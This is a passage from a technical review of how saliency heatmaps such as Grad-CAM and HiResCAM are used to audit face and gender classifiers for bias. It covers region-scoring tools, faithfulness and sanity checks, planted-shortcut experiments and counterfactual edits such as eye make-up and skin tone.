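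The researchers kept 10,458 frontal faces from the test images and averaged the maps separately for "yes" and "no". For each attribute, they also marked the area where they expected the evidence, such as the band around the eyes for eyeglasses, and computed the share of the map's total brightness inside it. Many of the attributes are rare, so "no" is correct for most faces.

| Attribute | Share of faces with it | Brightness in expected area, "yes" | Brightness in expected area, "no" |
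|---|---|---|---|
| Wearing lipstick | 47% | 41% | 37% |
| Heavy make-up | 38% | 62% | 24% |
| Arched eyebrows | 27% | 62% | 6% |
| Eyeglasses | 6.5% | 71% | 0.1% |
| Wearing hat | 5% | 89% | 0.2% |

When nearly all faces lacked an attribute, the average heatmap for "no" answers was blank or bright in one corner, usually the bottom left. Yet these were the network's most accurate answers. For example, it wrongly detected eyeglasses on only 0.2% of the faces without them.

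Zhang and colleagues attribute the blank maps to the constant that the network adds to each score, which they call the bias neuron. They reason that if no cell of the map supports "no", the constant must have produced that answer. This holds for a network whose score is an average of cell totals plus a constant, but it doesn't show that the network ignores the eyes of people without glasses. Suppose the constant is −3 and a glasses detector adds 5 when glasses are present and nothing otherwise. A face without glasses scores −3 and has a blank map, while the same face with glasses scores 2. The answer depends on the eye region in both cases, because adding or removing glasses would change it. The real network seems to work roughly like this, since it missed only 1.8% of the faces with glasses.

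The bright corners are harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network learned to use them as a second constant, because they never contain anything relevant. Blacking out the corners and comparing the scores would test this directly, but the researchers instead retrained the network with extra weight on the rare answers. The corners went dark in the average maps, and the share of brightness around the eyes for "no eyeglasses" rose from 0.1% to 57%. The share of necklaces the network missed fell from 51% to 15%, but the share of bare necks on which it wrongly reported a necklace rose from 4% to 23%. The balance of the training data therefore affects heatmaps as well as errors, at least for this type of network.

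Grad-CAM itself causes some of the missing brightness. For "no arched eyebrows", the share of brightness in the expected area was 6% with Grad-CAM, 24% with HiResCAM, and 32% with a variant that removes negative values before adding up the channels. In that variant, evidence against the answer can't cancel evidence for it in the same cell.

In CelebA, the answers with the fewest errors had the least orderly maps, so the orderly "male" maps in the DeepFace audit are weak evidence of competence.

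### Scoring regions with FaceX

The expected areas in the CelebA study were blocks of 32 pixels, drawn once for all faces. FaceX, the method of Sarridis and colleagues, follows the outline of each individual face. It uses a segmentation, which assigns every pixel to one of 19 regions. Among these are the skin, nose, hair, background, upper and lower lip, and each eye, eyebrow and ear, as well as four accessories: eyeglasses, earrings, necklaces and hats. If $G_i$ is the heatmap of photograph $i$, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and $M_{i,r}$ is 1 inside region $r$ and 0 elsewhere, the score of the region is its average brightness:

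$$\mathrm{IoR}_{i,r} = \frac{\sum_{h,w} G_i(h,w)\,M_{i,r}(h,w)}{\sum_{h,w} M_{i,r}(h,w)}$$

FaceX then averages the score over all photographs that contain the region, so only people in hats count towards the score for hats. It paints the 19 averages on a drawing of a face and adds the brightest image patches from each region to show what the highlighted lips or hair looked like. The authors recommend enlarging the photographs to 512 by 512 pixels, which gives a ResNet a finer grid of 16 by 16 cells instead of 7 by 7.

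Ranking face regions across a whole test set is better than looking at a few heatmaps, as a gender classifier that Sarridis and colleagues trained to use lipstick shows. The mouth was bright in only some of the classifier's six sample heatmaps, so an auditor who saw only the others could have concluded that it did not use lipstick. Across the whole test set, the lips ranked first among the 19 regions.

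The researchers repeated the test with other attributes, and with age as the label instead of gender. The region of the planted attribute ranked first in 6 of 12 experiments, and its average rank was 2.25. The worst result was for a gender classifier trained on data in which eyeglasses correlated with gender, where the glasses ranked sixth, behind regions such as the eyes, eyebrows and nose. FaceX may have missed the shortcut, or the classifier may not have learned it. Sarridis and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth, because skewed training data don't guarantee that a network relies on the planted attribute. When they planted earrings, for instance, the lips were brighter than the earrings, possibly because the network had found lipstick easier to learn.

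They could have narrowed this down because their test photographs were balanced across the label and the planted attribute. A classifier that relies on glasses should make many more errors on faces whose combination of glasses and gender does not match the pattern in the training data. Comparing those error rates with the FaceX ranks would show whether the high-ranking regions are the ones that affect the output.

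FaceX also gives different results for two gender classifiers trained without a planted shortcut. The lips ranked first for the one trained on CelebA but 13th for the one trained on FairFace, which fits the close link between lipstick and gender in CelebA. Hair ranked near the bottom for both (18th and 16th), but that is weak evidence that hair doesn't matter. The score is an average over the region's area, so a large area of hair with one bright patch gets a low score, while a small earring beside one bright cell can score highly. FaceX also scales each heatmap before averaging, so a face with weak evidence counts as much as one with strong evidence.

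The bias-testing toolkit MAI-BIAS includes FaceX. The toolkit's report page, *Image explanations*, says that the heatmap shows where the model focuses and that the analysis helps find biases in the model's reasoning. Users may not notice how much more evidence the second claim requires.

### BiasX and gender differences in errors

*BiasX*, by Mape, Lucero and Sy, uses landmarks instead of a full segmentation. Their software makes a Grad-CAM++ heatmap, keeps the areas above a brightness threshold and draws a box around each. Another program places 468 landmarks on the face, which define boxes for the nose, lips, eyes and other features. If a bright area's box overlaps a feature's box enough, the software labels the area with that feature's name.

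The bias score compares how often a feature is bright in the heatmaps of misclassified women and misclassified men. If the nose is bright for 60% of the misclassified women and 40% of the misclassified men, its score is 0.2. The overall BiasX score is the mean across features. The paper presents the feature scores as measures of how much each feature contributes to the errors, which is a claim about reliance. But the scores leave out correctly classified faces, and a nose that is bright in most errors may be just as bright in those.

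For correctly classified women, Mape and colleagues report the highest heatmap values for the chin and lips, at about 0.60 each. For correctly classified men, the highest values were for the nose (0.66) and eyes (0.63). These differences are fairly small. The researchers also chose the network's design partly because its heatmaps were easy to interpret, so the pattern may not carry over to classifiers that people actually use.

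They also trained 45 networks on data with different proportions of men and women, and compared the BiasX score with the gap in error rates between the sexes. The two were essentially unrelated (rank correlation −0.14, p = 0.36). They conclude that BiasX adds information that error rates lack, but the score may also have little to do with unequal errors. To decide between these explanations, someone would have to change a high-scoring feature and see whether the error gap changes.

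In a further experiment, Mape and colleagues covered one feature in the training photographs of only one gender. When they covered women's lips, the value for the forehead rose by 0.16. When they covered men's eyes, the value for the chin rose by 0.13. They interpret this as the network compensating for the missing feature. But a patch that appears on only one gender perfectly predicts the label, so the networks may have learned to rely on the patch. The experiment changes the faces, as a test of reliance should, but it measures the effect on the heatmap rather than on individual scores.

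### Findings that others can check

Borsukiewicz, Klein and Samhi (2025), in *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks*, tested whether the areas marked by their heatmaps affect the output of nine face recognition networks, using photographs of 1,000 celebrities. Their method adapts LayerCAM to the similarity between two photographs. They applied it to early layers because a late layer in one of the networks had a grid of only 3 by 3 cells.

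The nose accounted for 18.9% to 29.7% of the brightest 1% of pixels, depending on the network. Such shares vary greatly with the cutoff. In one example, the authors kept only pixels above half the maximum brightness, and over 88% of them were on the nose. With a lower cutoff, most of the face appeared, at about a tenth of the strength.

They then blacked out the 1% of pixels that were brightest in one network's heatmaps and measured the similarity again. It fell by an average of 0.115, from about 0.47, compared with 0.029 when they blacked out the same number of random pixels. The drop was larger than for random pixels in all nine networks. This is evidence that the networks rely on those pixels, but it would be stronger if the random pixels had also come from the middle of the face. The result could partly reflect the already accepted fact that the centre of a face matters more than the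 background.

Li, Hoogs and Xu (2022), in *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*, trained a second network, the discoverer, to divide photographs with the same gender label into two groups so that a gender classifier's average confidence differed as much as possible between them. They did not specify which attribute should separate the groups. For women, the groups differed in how much hair was visible, and CAM maps of the discoverer were bright on the hair.

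The researchers then compared photographs of the same woman from both groups. The classifier gave a lower probability of "female" when less of her hair was visible, even though all the women in the examples had long hair. Since CelebA records which photographs show the same person, other researchers can repeat the comparison on any gender classifier. The photographs also differ in pose and hairstyle, so the comparison does not establish that hair area is the cause, but an auditor could test this by covering part of the hair in a single photograph. People used the heatmap to name what the discoverer had found, but the evidence about the classifier comes from its probabilities.

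### How the papers word their conclusions

Several of these papers word a conclusion as reliance or reasoning when the heatmaps alone support only a location claim.

| Source | Wording | Type of claim | Evidence besides heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | "the essential facial areas that the network based on to make classification decisions" | Reliance | None; pictures only |
| *MMME* | "capable of focusing on key visual regions" | Location | None; pictures only |
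| Korchi and Waga | "spatial attention does not establish causality" | Location | None; pictures only |
| Bárdos-Deák and colleagues | "the most important areas for the face photo-based age models" | Reliance | None for facial regions; averaged pictures only |
| Jaiswal and colleagues, before fine-tuning | "a more systematic region of interest" | Location | None; single and averaged pictures |
| Jaiswal and colleagues, after fine-tuning | "a clear change in the model's decision making process" | Reasoning | Changed error rates |
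| Zhang and colleagues | "almost solely based on the bias neuron of the final classification layer" | Reasoning | Retraining with balanced weights |
| Sarridis and colleagues | "effectively uses the Wearing_Lipstick attribute as a shortcut to predict Gender" | Reliance | A shortcut planted in the training data |
| Mape and colleagues | "how specific facial features contribute to misclassifications" | Reliance | Retraining with covered features |
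| Borsukiewicz and colleagues | "which facial areas contribute most to recognition" | Reliance | Blacked-out pixels |
| Li and colleagues | "lower predicted probabilities on the female images with smaller visible hair areas" | Difference in scores, which suggests reliance | Photographs of the same person |

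## Does a bright region mean that the classifier used it?

An auditor who concludes that a classifier relies on the eyes because the heatmap is bright there assumes that the heatmap is faithful, meaning it reflects what influences the output. Whether this is safe to assume depends partly on the network's final layers. In a standard ResNet, Grad-CAM correctly shows how much each cell of the heatmap's grid contributed in the last step of the computation, although each cell may depend on much more of the face than the square it covers. In networks that skip global average pooling, as face recognition networks commonly do, the brightest cell may have added nothing to the score.

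### An error from averaging gradients

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, trace this error to the step that averages each channel's gradients into one weight. Take the toy face classifier again, with the eyes in the top row and the mouth in the bottom row. This time it has a single channel, and instead of averaging the channel it gives every cell a weight of its own. For one photograph, the feature map and the gradients are

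$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The score is $1 \times 3 + 0 \times 1 + 4 \times 0 + 0 \times 0 = 3$, all of it from the left eye. The gradients in this network are the weights, so Grad-CAM averages the four weights, gets 1, and multiplies the whole feature map by 1. The heatmap is therefore a copy of the feature map, with 1 at the left eye and 4 at the left side of the mouth. The mouth cell is the brightest, but its weight is zero, so changing its value would not change the score.

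Averaging can also highlight a cell that counts against the label. If the bottom-left weight were −1, that cell would lower the score by 4. The average gradient would still be positive, at 0.75, so the cell would still be the brightest. Within one channel, Grad-CAM can only copy the feature map's pattern or reverse it, whatever the weights of the individual cells.

HiResCAM, the method that Draelos and Carin propose, leaves out the averaging. It multiplies each cell by its own gradient and then adds up the channels:

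$$L^c_{\text{HiRes}} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

The symbol $\odot$ means cell-by-cell multiplication. In the example, the product is 3 at the left eye and 0 everywhere else. If a single layer of weights connects the last feature maps to the score, the cells of the HiResCAM map always add up to the score, apart from the constant. Draelos and Carin use this to prove that the map marks exactly the cells that raise the score in such networks.

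A standard ResNet-18 avoids the error because global average pooling gives every cell of a channel the same gradient, so averaging the gradients doesn't change them. CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM therefore give the same map at the last layer of such networks, which include ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets. Zhang and Günther ran Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and got identical scores on five of six measures and a difference of 0.0001 on the other.

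This means that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM must give the same results at the last layer of a standard ResNet-50. They gave different results for "no arched eyebrows" in the CelebA audit by Zhang, Bieri and Günther, so the layer, the end of the network or the software must have differed from the standard case.

Networks that flatten their last feature maps have no such protection, since each position has its own weight. VGG adds layers after flattening, and Draelos and Carin offer no guarantee for either method on networks like that. They know of no gradient-based method with a guarantee for every architecture.

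Grad-CAM's maps differed from the true contributions of the cells in a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 that had been modified to end in one layer of weights without averaging. On 1,449 everyday photographs, the distance between the two was above zero for all 20 object classes. For the ResNet, it ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, with 1.08 for people. HiResCAM's map served as the reference, so its own distance was zero by definition. Grad-CAM's error therefore occurs in real networks, but the distances have no natural scale, so it is hard to say how often the error would mislead an auditor.

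In maps for lung abnormalities on two chest scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs for the same network and scans. Draelos and Carin also showed crowd workers pairs of maps without naming the methods. For photographs of people, the workers judged the Grad-CAM map more focused on the person 65% of the time and the HiResCAM map 22% of the time. Grad-CAM is the less faithful method, so a heatmap's focus on the face is not evidence that it reflects the classifier's computation.

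### Which pixels a cell depends on

HiResCAM's guarantee covers cells of the last grid, but auditors draw conclusions about the pixels under those cells, and a cell can also depend on pixels elsewhere in the photograph. A cell computed with a 3 by 3 filter depends on 3 by 3 cells in the layer below. Each of those depends on 3 by 3 cells in the layer below that, so two layers cover 5 by 5. The area grows faster after each layer that shrinks the map. In ResNet-18, it reaches 435 pixels across, wider than the 224-pixel photograph, so nearly every pixel can affect nearly every cell. The actual influence may be much more concentrated, but only measurement can show that.

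Zhang and Günther made such a measurement by altering photographs to push a cell's values towards zero. They found that some top-row cells depended on the centre of the face in face recognition networks with 50 and 101 layers, but not in one with 34. An object classifier gave a more mixed result on a photograph of a bear. Some cells depended on the head or an ear, and others on most of the body and the background.

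HiResCAM and CAM also enlarge the grid, so they can misplace evidence in the same way as Grad-CAM. FaceX's region scores can misplace it too, because they assign a cell's brightness to whichever facial part lies underneath.

The test may not find the pixels that filled a cell. Its technique, which Günther and others originally developed to fool face recognition systems, finds the pixels that most easily empty the cell when altered slightly. A simpler check would be to cover the nose and see how much the top row of the grid changes.

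### Agreement with occlusion maps

The original Grad-CAM paper includes a test of faithfulness that favours the method. Selvaraju and colleagues compared the heatmaps of 2,510 photographs with occlusion maps by calculating their rank correlation, which measures how similarly the two maps rank the parts of an image by importance.

Grad-CAM's average correlation was 0.254, higher than those of the other methods: 0.220 for c-MWP, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, which follows gradients back to the pixels and drops negative gradients. The paper concludes that Grad-CAM is more faithful than existing methods. The ranking supports that conclusion, but a correlation of 0.254 means that the two orderings share only about 6% of their variation.

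The occlusion maps may cause some of the disagreement. A covering patch adds an edge and a blank area to the photograph, and the network may respond to these. Grad-CAM also sets all negative cells to zero, so it cannot rank the places where covering a patch would raise the score.

The choice of photographs favours Grad-CAM, though. They showed objects in their surroundings, so part of a map's correlation could come just from separating the object from the background. A tight crop of a face has little background. Ranking the eyes above the mouth is harder, and the correlation of 0.254 may overstate how well Grad-CAM does it.

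### What the randomisation checks prove

A method could ignore the network and still produce convincing pictures. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that an edge detector, which outlines sharp changes in brightness, gives results much like some saliency maps. The paper introduced two checks to detect methods that ignore the network.

The first check replaced the learned weights of an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet with random numbers, in 17 stages from the last layer back to the first. After each stage, a new heatmap was compared with the original. Grad-CAM's heatmap changed, but Guided Backpropagation's stayed almost the same even when no learned weights remained.

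For the second check, they trained small networks on simple images of digits and clothing with shuffled labels, so that a network could only memorise which image had which label. Grad-CAM's maps for these networks differed from its maps for networks trained on the correct labels and broke up into disconnected patches.

Grad-CAM passed both checks, so its maps depend on the network's learned weights and on the relationship between images and labels in the training data. This rules out the edge-detector explanation, but it does not show that the maps mark the right places. If someone turned all the maps from a perfectly faithful method upside down, the flipped maps would still change whenever the originals did. The altered method would therefore pass both checks while placing the evidence from the eyes on the chin. Adebayo and colleagues describe the checks as a way to rule methods out.

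Whether Grad-CAM passes the test depends on how change is measured. One measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares local patterns of brightness in two pictures. By this measure, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of Guided Backpropagation, which failed the test. This may be because Grad-CAM maps are smooth blobs on a dark background, and two such maps can have a high SSIM score even when the blobs have moved. An auditor who compares maps by eye might also miss the change.

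The first check would be easy to run on a face classifier, and it would help interpret the central blob that John and colleagues found in three different face networks. If the same architecture with random weights also produces a bright nose, then a bright nose after training is weak evidence of what the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends such baselines for interpretability research generally. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found a response to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper also points out that people can alter a saliency map without changing the network's predictions.

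### Shortcuts that researchers planted

Researchers can test a heatmap more directly by building a network whose cue they know in advance. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, they pasted a hospital tag onto every image of a child before puberty and trained a network to sort the images by bone age.

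They also confirmed that the network had learned the shortcut, which Sarridis and colleagues did not do when they planted lipstick and eyeglasses. They tested for reliance without using a heatmap, by adding the tag to X-rays that the network had placed in other age groups and counting how many switched to "pre-puberty". They classed a network as relying on the tag if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

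The study covered four methods that assign importance to individual pixels, including Guided Backpropagation but not Grad-CAM. When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at tagged X-rays, the maps confirmed the shortcut fairly well. The maps' similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 on the SSIM scale, where unrelated images score close to 0.

But the maps for normal networks also highlighted the tag, even though it hardly affected those networks' answers. For these networks, the similarity to the ideal map was 0.46 to 0.61 for the hand X-rays and 0.73 to 0.81 for the dogs. A bright tag was therefore poor evidence that the network used it.

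The other failure involved shortcuts that the auditor does not know about. Such an auditor may have only images without the tag, so the researchers compared maps of untagged images from the two kinds of network. They conclude that the maps gave no reliable warning. Their numbers are less clear, because the maps did differ. For three of the four methods, the similarity between the networks on the hand X-rays was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the paper's own scale. But in practice an auditor has one network and no normal network to compare it with, and nothing in a map of an untagged X-ray would suggest a tag.

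When the shortcut was a blurred background instead of a tag, even someone who knew what to look for could not reliably find it in the maps. Face datasets can contain similar shortcuts, for example if the photographs of one group come from better cameras.

It is unclear how much of this applies to Grad-CAM. Some of the pixel methods respond strongly to sharp edges, and a printed tag has many of them, so Grad-CAM might raise fewer false alarms. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also gives a more favorable view of explanation methods in general, arguing that some may detect shortcuts that nobody suspected.

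An experiment in Birchfield's textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) did include Grad-CAM. Birchfield trained two small networks to tell cats from cars, using 300 photographs of each. For one network, every car photograph in the training set had a white 5-by-5-pixel square in the top-left corner. Birchfield then counted how often the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell within the square's position.

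| Training photographs | Test photographs | Accuracy | Brightest point in the square's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the square | With the square | 83.5% | 0% |
| With the square on cars | With the square | 98.0% | 100% |
| With the square on cars | Without the square | 63.0% | 92% |

Grad-CAM clearly succeeded in the first two rows. It marked the square in the network that relied on it and did not mark it in the network that didn't. The pixel methods did worse with the hospital tag.

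The last row is harder to interpret. In 92% of the photographs without a square, the map still peaked in the corner where the square would have been. Birchfield considers this a strength of Grad-CAM, because the map exposes the shortcut even when the square is absent. The fall in accuracy from 98% to 63% shows that the network does depend on that corner. But an auditor with only these photographs would see a bright patch on sky or road and couldn't tell what the network had learned to detect there. Similarly, if a face classifier had learned to detect lipstick, its map would highlight the mouth of someone with bare lips.

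The 92% could also come from blank maps. If no cell supports the class, ReLU leaves the map blank, and when all the values are equal, common software returns the first cell, at the top left, as the maximum. A network that has learned to treat the square as the sign of a car may well give blank maps for photographs without the square, much as the CelebA network did for faces without glasses. Repeating the experiment with the square at the bottom right would test this.

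### When two classes share a heatmap

If a bright region showed why the network chose a label, the map for a different label should usually look different. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested this on photographs that four networks had classified correctly. For each photograph, they drew a map for each of the network's top two labels, kept the brightest 5% of pixels in each map, and calculated how many of these pixels the two maps shared. A method passed if a statistical test showed that the median overlap was below 50%.

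Grad-CAM failed on ResNet-50, VGG-19 and ConvNeXt. The p-value was 1 for ResNet-50 and VGG-19, which in this one-sided test means that the overlaps tended strongly to be high. For ConvNeXt it was 0.87, so that result is less decisive.

Grad-CAM did pass on DenseNet-201, but only at the last convolution, where fewer than 20 channels were active for a typical class. It failed when Williamson and colleagues tested it at the normalisation layer just before the final averaging. The later layer is more relevant to an audit because the last convolution supplies only 32 of the 1,920 channels that the classifier averages. A map of those 32 leaves out nearly all of what goes into the score.

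These results don't necessarily conflict with the well-known pictures in which Grad-CAM marks the cat for "cat" and the dog for "dog", because the two classes in those pictures are in different places. A network's top two predictions are often two names for the same object, such as two breeds of dog, and both scores may depend on the dog's head. High overlap between their maps is then not an error, because each map marks whatever raises its score, including features that raise the rival score equally, like the eye channel in the toy example with two outputs.

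Faces are closer to the second situation, because the picture contains only one object. Suppose an expression classifier labels a face "fear" and ranks "surprise" second. If the maps for both labels are bright on the eyes and mouth, neither map explains why the classifier chose "fear" over "surprise". A gender classifier with a single output is an exception. Its "male" and "female" maps have opposite signs in every cell, so their bright areas never overlap.

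CASE, the alternative that Williamson and colleagues propose, removes the shared part. It finds the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target, averages their gradients, and subtracts from the target's gradient the component that points in the same direction as that average. CASE passed the overlap test on all four networks, but it was not clearly better than Grad-CAM at finding influential pixels. On ResNet-50, erasing the brightest 5% of pixels lowered the network's confidence by an average of 0.141 with CASE and 0.136 with Grad-CAM, a difference that chance could easily explain.

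### Deleting and inserting pixels

A common way to score faithfulness is to erase the pixels that are brightest in the heatmap and run the network again. The deletion test does this in stages, from the brightest pixels to the darkest, and records the output after each stage. The deletion score is the area under the resulting curve. A low score is good because it means the output dropped sharply early on.

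In the first toy face, for example, Grad-CAM gave the four cells the values 2, 1, 0.75 and 0.25, which add up to the score of 4. Suppose that erasing a cell removes exactly its contribution. Erasing the cells from brightest to darkest lowers the score from 4 to 2, 1, 0.25 and then 0, and the area under the curve is 0.33 of the maximum. Erasing them from darkest to brightest lowers it to 3.75, 3, 2 and then 0, and the area is 0.67 of the maximum.

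The insertion test starts with a blank image and restores the brightest pixels first, so a high score is good. For the toy face it gives 0.67, the same as erasing the darkest cells first. These two scores always match if both tests fill the blank areas the same way, because they show the network the same partly erased faces. So if a method's deletion and insertion scores are equal, erasing its brightest pixels first does no more damage than erasing its darkest pixels first.

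In one of Zhang and Günther's face recognition tests, Grad-CAM's deletion and insertion scores were almost equal. The scores measured how accurately a network could still tell whether two photographs showed the same person. For people in sunglasses and a network with 50 layers, Grad-CAM scored 75.23 for deletion and 75.21 for insertion. If both tests filled the blank areas in the same way, its ranking of the pixels was useless in this case. A version of Grad-CAM that multiplies cell by cell, without averaging the gradients, scored 59.71 for deletion and 90.88 for insertion.

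Zhang and Günther found the same pattern across three networks and eight conditions, including scarves, side views and low resolution. The cell-by-cell version beat Grad-CAM on both scores in all 24 combinations. Grad-CAM was still sometimes useful. With side views and the deepest network, for example, it scored 74.91 for deletion and 85.21 for insertion. These results are expected from the averaging error, because these networks flatten their last feature maps.

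Both tests replace the erased pixels with something else, and the choice of replacement can change the result. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared four replacements on a vision transformer that sorts breast scans into three classes. The table gives some of the deletion scores, where lower is better. The random column gives the scores for erasing patches in random order.

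| What replaces an erased patch | Random order | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, darker than anything in the scans | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| White, brighter than anything in the scans | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| The darkest value in the same scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Nothing: the network skips the patch | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black patches, neither method could be told apart from a random order. When the network skipped the patches instead, both methods were clearly better than random. The black patches were probably so unlike a normal scan that they disrupted the network wherever they appeared. Erasing patches at random then lowered the network's confidence almost as fast as erasing them in either method's order, which hid the differences between methods.

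Grad-CAM also did better than HiResCAM with every replacement. The proof by Draelos and Carin covers only convolutional networks that end in one layer of weights, so this result does not contradict it. The result is more favorable to Grad-CAM on transformers than the near-zero correlations that Ali and colleagues found, although this transformer classified only 57% of the test scans correctly.

Skipping a patch works only in transformers, so a convolutional face classifier needs a replacement for the patch, and every option has a drawback. A black bar over the eyes looks like sunglasses, which a gender classifier may treat as evidence. Zhang and Günther point out that blurring may remove too little, since modern networks perform well on heavily blurred images. Filling the area with skin colour produces a face without eyes, which no training set contains.

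A deletion score thus mixes the effect of losing a region with the effect of whatever covers it. An auditor can partly separate the two by using several coverings and placing the same coverings elsewhere on the face. If black, blurred and skin-coloured patches over the eyes all lower the classifier's score, and the same patches over the cheeks do not, the auditor has good evidence that the classifier relies on the eyes, whether or not the heatmap was bright there.

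## Can a heatmap show which property of a facial region mattered?

A Grad-CAM heatmap does not show which property of a facial region mattered. Covering the eyes in a photograph has the same limitation, because it hides their shape, their make-up, any glasses and the light falling on them all at once. If a gender classifier's score then drops, the auditor knows that something about the eye region matters, but not what. A heatmap can suggest a property to test, such as eye make-up, but the test requires counterfactual images.

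### Why one heatmap fits several explanations

Grad-CAM adds the channels together before drawing the map, so the map shows how much evidence a cell contained but not which channel supplied it. Suppose one version of the toy gender classifier has a channel that detects eyeliner, and another has a channel that detects eye shape instead. For a photograph of a woman wearing eyeliner, each of these channels has the values 4 and 2 in the top row, where the eyes are, and a weight of 2 towards "female". The mouth adds 1 in each network, so both networks give a score of 4 and identical heatmaps. If she takes off the eyeliner, the eyeliner network's score drops to 1, while the eye-shape network's score stays at 4.

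An auditor could look at the channels one at a time, but they are unlabeled, and a single channel may respond to both eyeliner and dark lashes. The image patches that FaceX displays alongside its region scores don't show which property mattered either, because a patch that shows eye makeup also shows the eye's shape.

Selvaraju and colleagues concede that when their heatmap correctly marks a cat, it remains unclear why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. Their remedy, Guided Grad-CAM, multiplies the enlarged heatmap by the much more detailed output of Guided Backpropagation. For the tiger cat, the result shows stripes and pointed ears. On a face, it might show lashes and the edge of the eyelid. But Guided Backpropagation's pictures hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random numbers, so the fine detail may come from edges in the photograph.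 A sharp picture of dark lashes also wouldn't show whether the network would respond differently without mascara.

Skin tone, lighting and image texture extend over the whole face rather than a distinct region. A classifier that relies on one of them may produce a map that is bright at the nose only because the face fills the middle of the picture.

*Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (Tong and Kagal, 2020) shows that the location of a heatmap can be a weak indicator of whether a classifier relies on a property such as gender. Tong and Kagal trained classifiers to distinguish doctors from nurses, using photographs with different proportions of men and women. They examined 200 Grad-CAM maps for each classifier and counted a map as a sign of gender bias if it was bright on the face, head or hair. The classifier trained only on male doctors and female nurses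 recognised 81% of male doctors but 63% of female doctors. With balanced training data, the figures were 79% and 82%. Gender had a much larger effect on the first classifier's answers, but the share of maps counted as signs of bias was only slightly higher, at 19% compared with 16%.

### Evidence that is absent

A classifier can also respond to the absence of a feature. For example, the lack of a beard is evidence for "female", but there is no obvious region for the heatmap to highlight.

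On a clean-shaven face, the toy classifier's beard channel is 0 in every cell. Adding a beard would halve the score, and the channel's gradient is still −0.5. But Grad-CAM multiplies that gradient by zero, so the channel adds nothing to the heatmap. Another network might have a channel that detects bare skin on the chin. Its heatmap would be bright there, but a network that responds to a narrow jaw could also produce a bright chin.

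Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign in Grad-CAM to map the regions that lower a score, and they call these maps "counterfactual explanations". They state that removing what is in the marked regions would make the network more confident, but they don't remove anything or run the network on a changed picture. They illustrate the method with a photograph of a cat and a dog, with one map for each animal. Reversing the sign doesn't help with the missing beard either, since 0.5 times zero is zero.

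With a counterfactual image, by contrast, an auditor can easily test the effect of an absent feature, for example by adding a beard to a clean-shaven face and measuring how much the score changes.

### The eye make-up experiment

In *Canonical Saliency Maps* (2021), John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar used a map to identify a specific property. They fine-tuned a VGG-16 face-recognition network on CelebA to predict gender, which it did with 98.4% accuracy. Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the centre of the face, so they used occlusion maps instead, covering one part of the face at a time with a square 15 pixels wide. They then used a three-dimensional face model to match each position to the corresponding point on a standard frontal face, so they could average maps of people in different poses. The average looked much the same after 1,000 photographs as after 10,000.

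The heatmap was brightest at the corners of the eyes. John and colleagues had expected the mouth, jaw and cheeks to stand out, since these areas show facial hair and differences in bone structure. They guessed that the network had learned to use eye make-up, because CelebA consists of photos of celebrities, who wear a lot of it.

To test the guess, they collected a few internet photographs of people with and without eye make-up and ran them through the network. Every man's score for "male" was lower when he wore make-up. Women's scores for "female" were lower without it, though usually by less. Some changes reversed the label, most often for East Asian men. One woman's score for "female" was 0.98 in one photograph and 0.06 in the other.

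The map showed the researchers that the eye corners mattered, which they hadn't expected. The idea that make-up was the reason came from what they knew about the training data, not from the map. Someone with different knowledge might have thought of false lashes, crow's feet or the shape of the eyelid. Because the map was made by covering parts of the face, it was better evidence of reliance on the eye corners than a Grad-CAM map would have been, but it was no better at showing which property of them mattered.

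John and colleagues compared existing photographs instead of editing one, so each pair could differ in lighting, expression, hair or retouching as well as make-up. Someone who wears eye make-up may well wear lipstick and foundation too. The changes all went in the predicted direction and some were very large, which is good evidence that make-up, or something that goes with it, affects this network. To show that the eyes are responsible, the researchers would have needed photographs in which only the eye make-up changed, and others in which only the lipstick changed.

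They also suggest that reliance on make-up may explain why many commercial systems misclassify women and people of some races, but they didn't test any of those systems for it.

### Skin tone, hair and lips

Some properties are much easier to edit than others. Muthukumar and colleagues could change skin tone in real photographs because it was nearly one-dimensional. They described each pixel by one number for brightness and two for colour. In 1,204 portraits of politicians, the two colour numbers for skin stayed in a narrow range, so almost all the difference between light and dark skin was in the brightness. One of their methods raised or lowered the brightness of every skin pixel by the same amount. The other, whose results looked more realistic, adjusted the whole range of skin brightness in a portrait to match that of a lighter or darker face.

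When the researchers lightened the skin of darker-skinned women, 87% of the scores from IBM's classifier changed by at most 0.1 with the simple method, and 77% with the realistic one. On average, the realistic method moved scores slightly towards "female", by somewhere between 0.003 and 0.071. When they darkened the skin of 296 lighter-skinned women, none or two became misclassified, depending on the method. Finding little effect in both directions is stronger evidence against the classifier relying on skin tone than finding little effect in only one.

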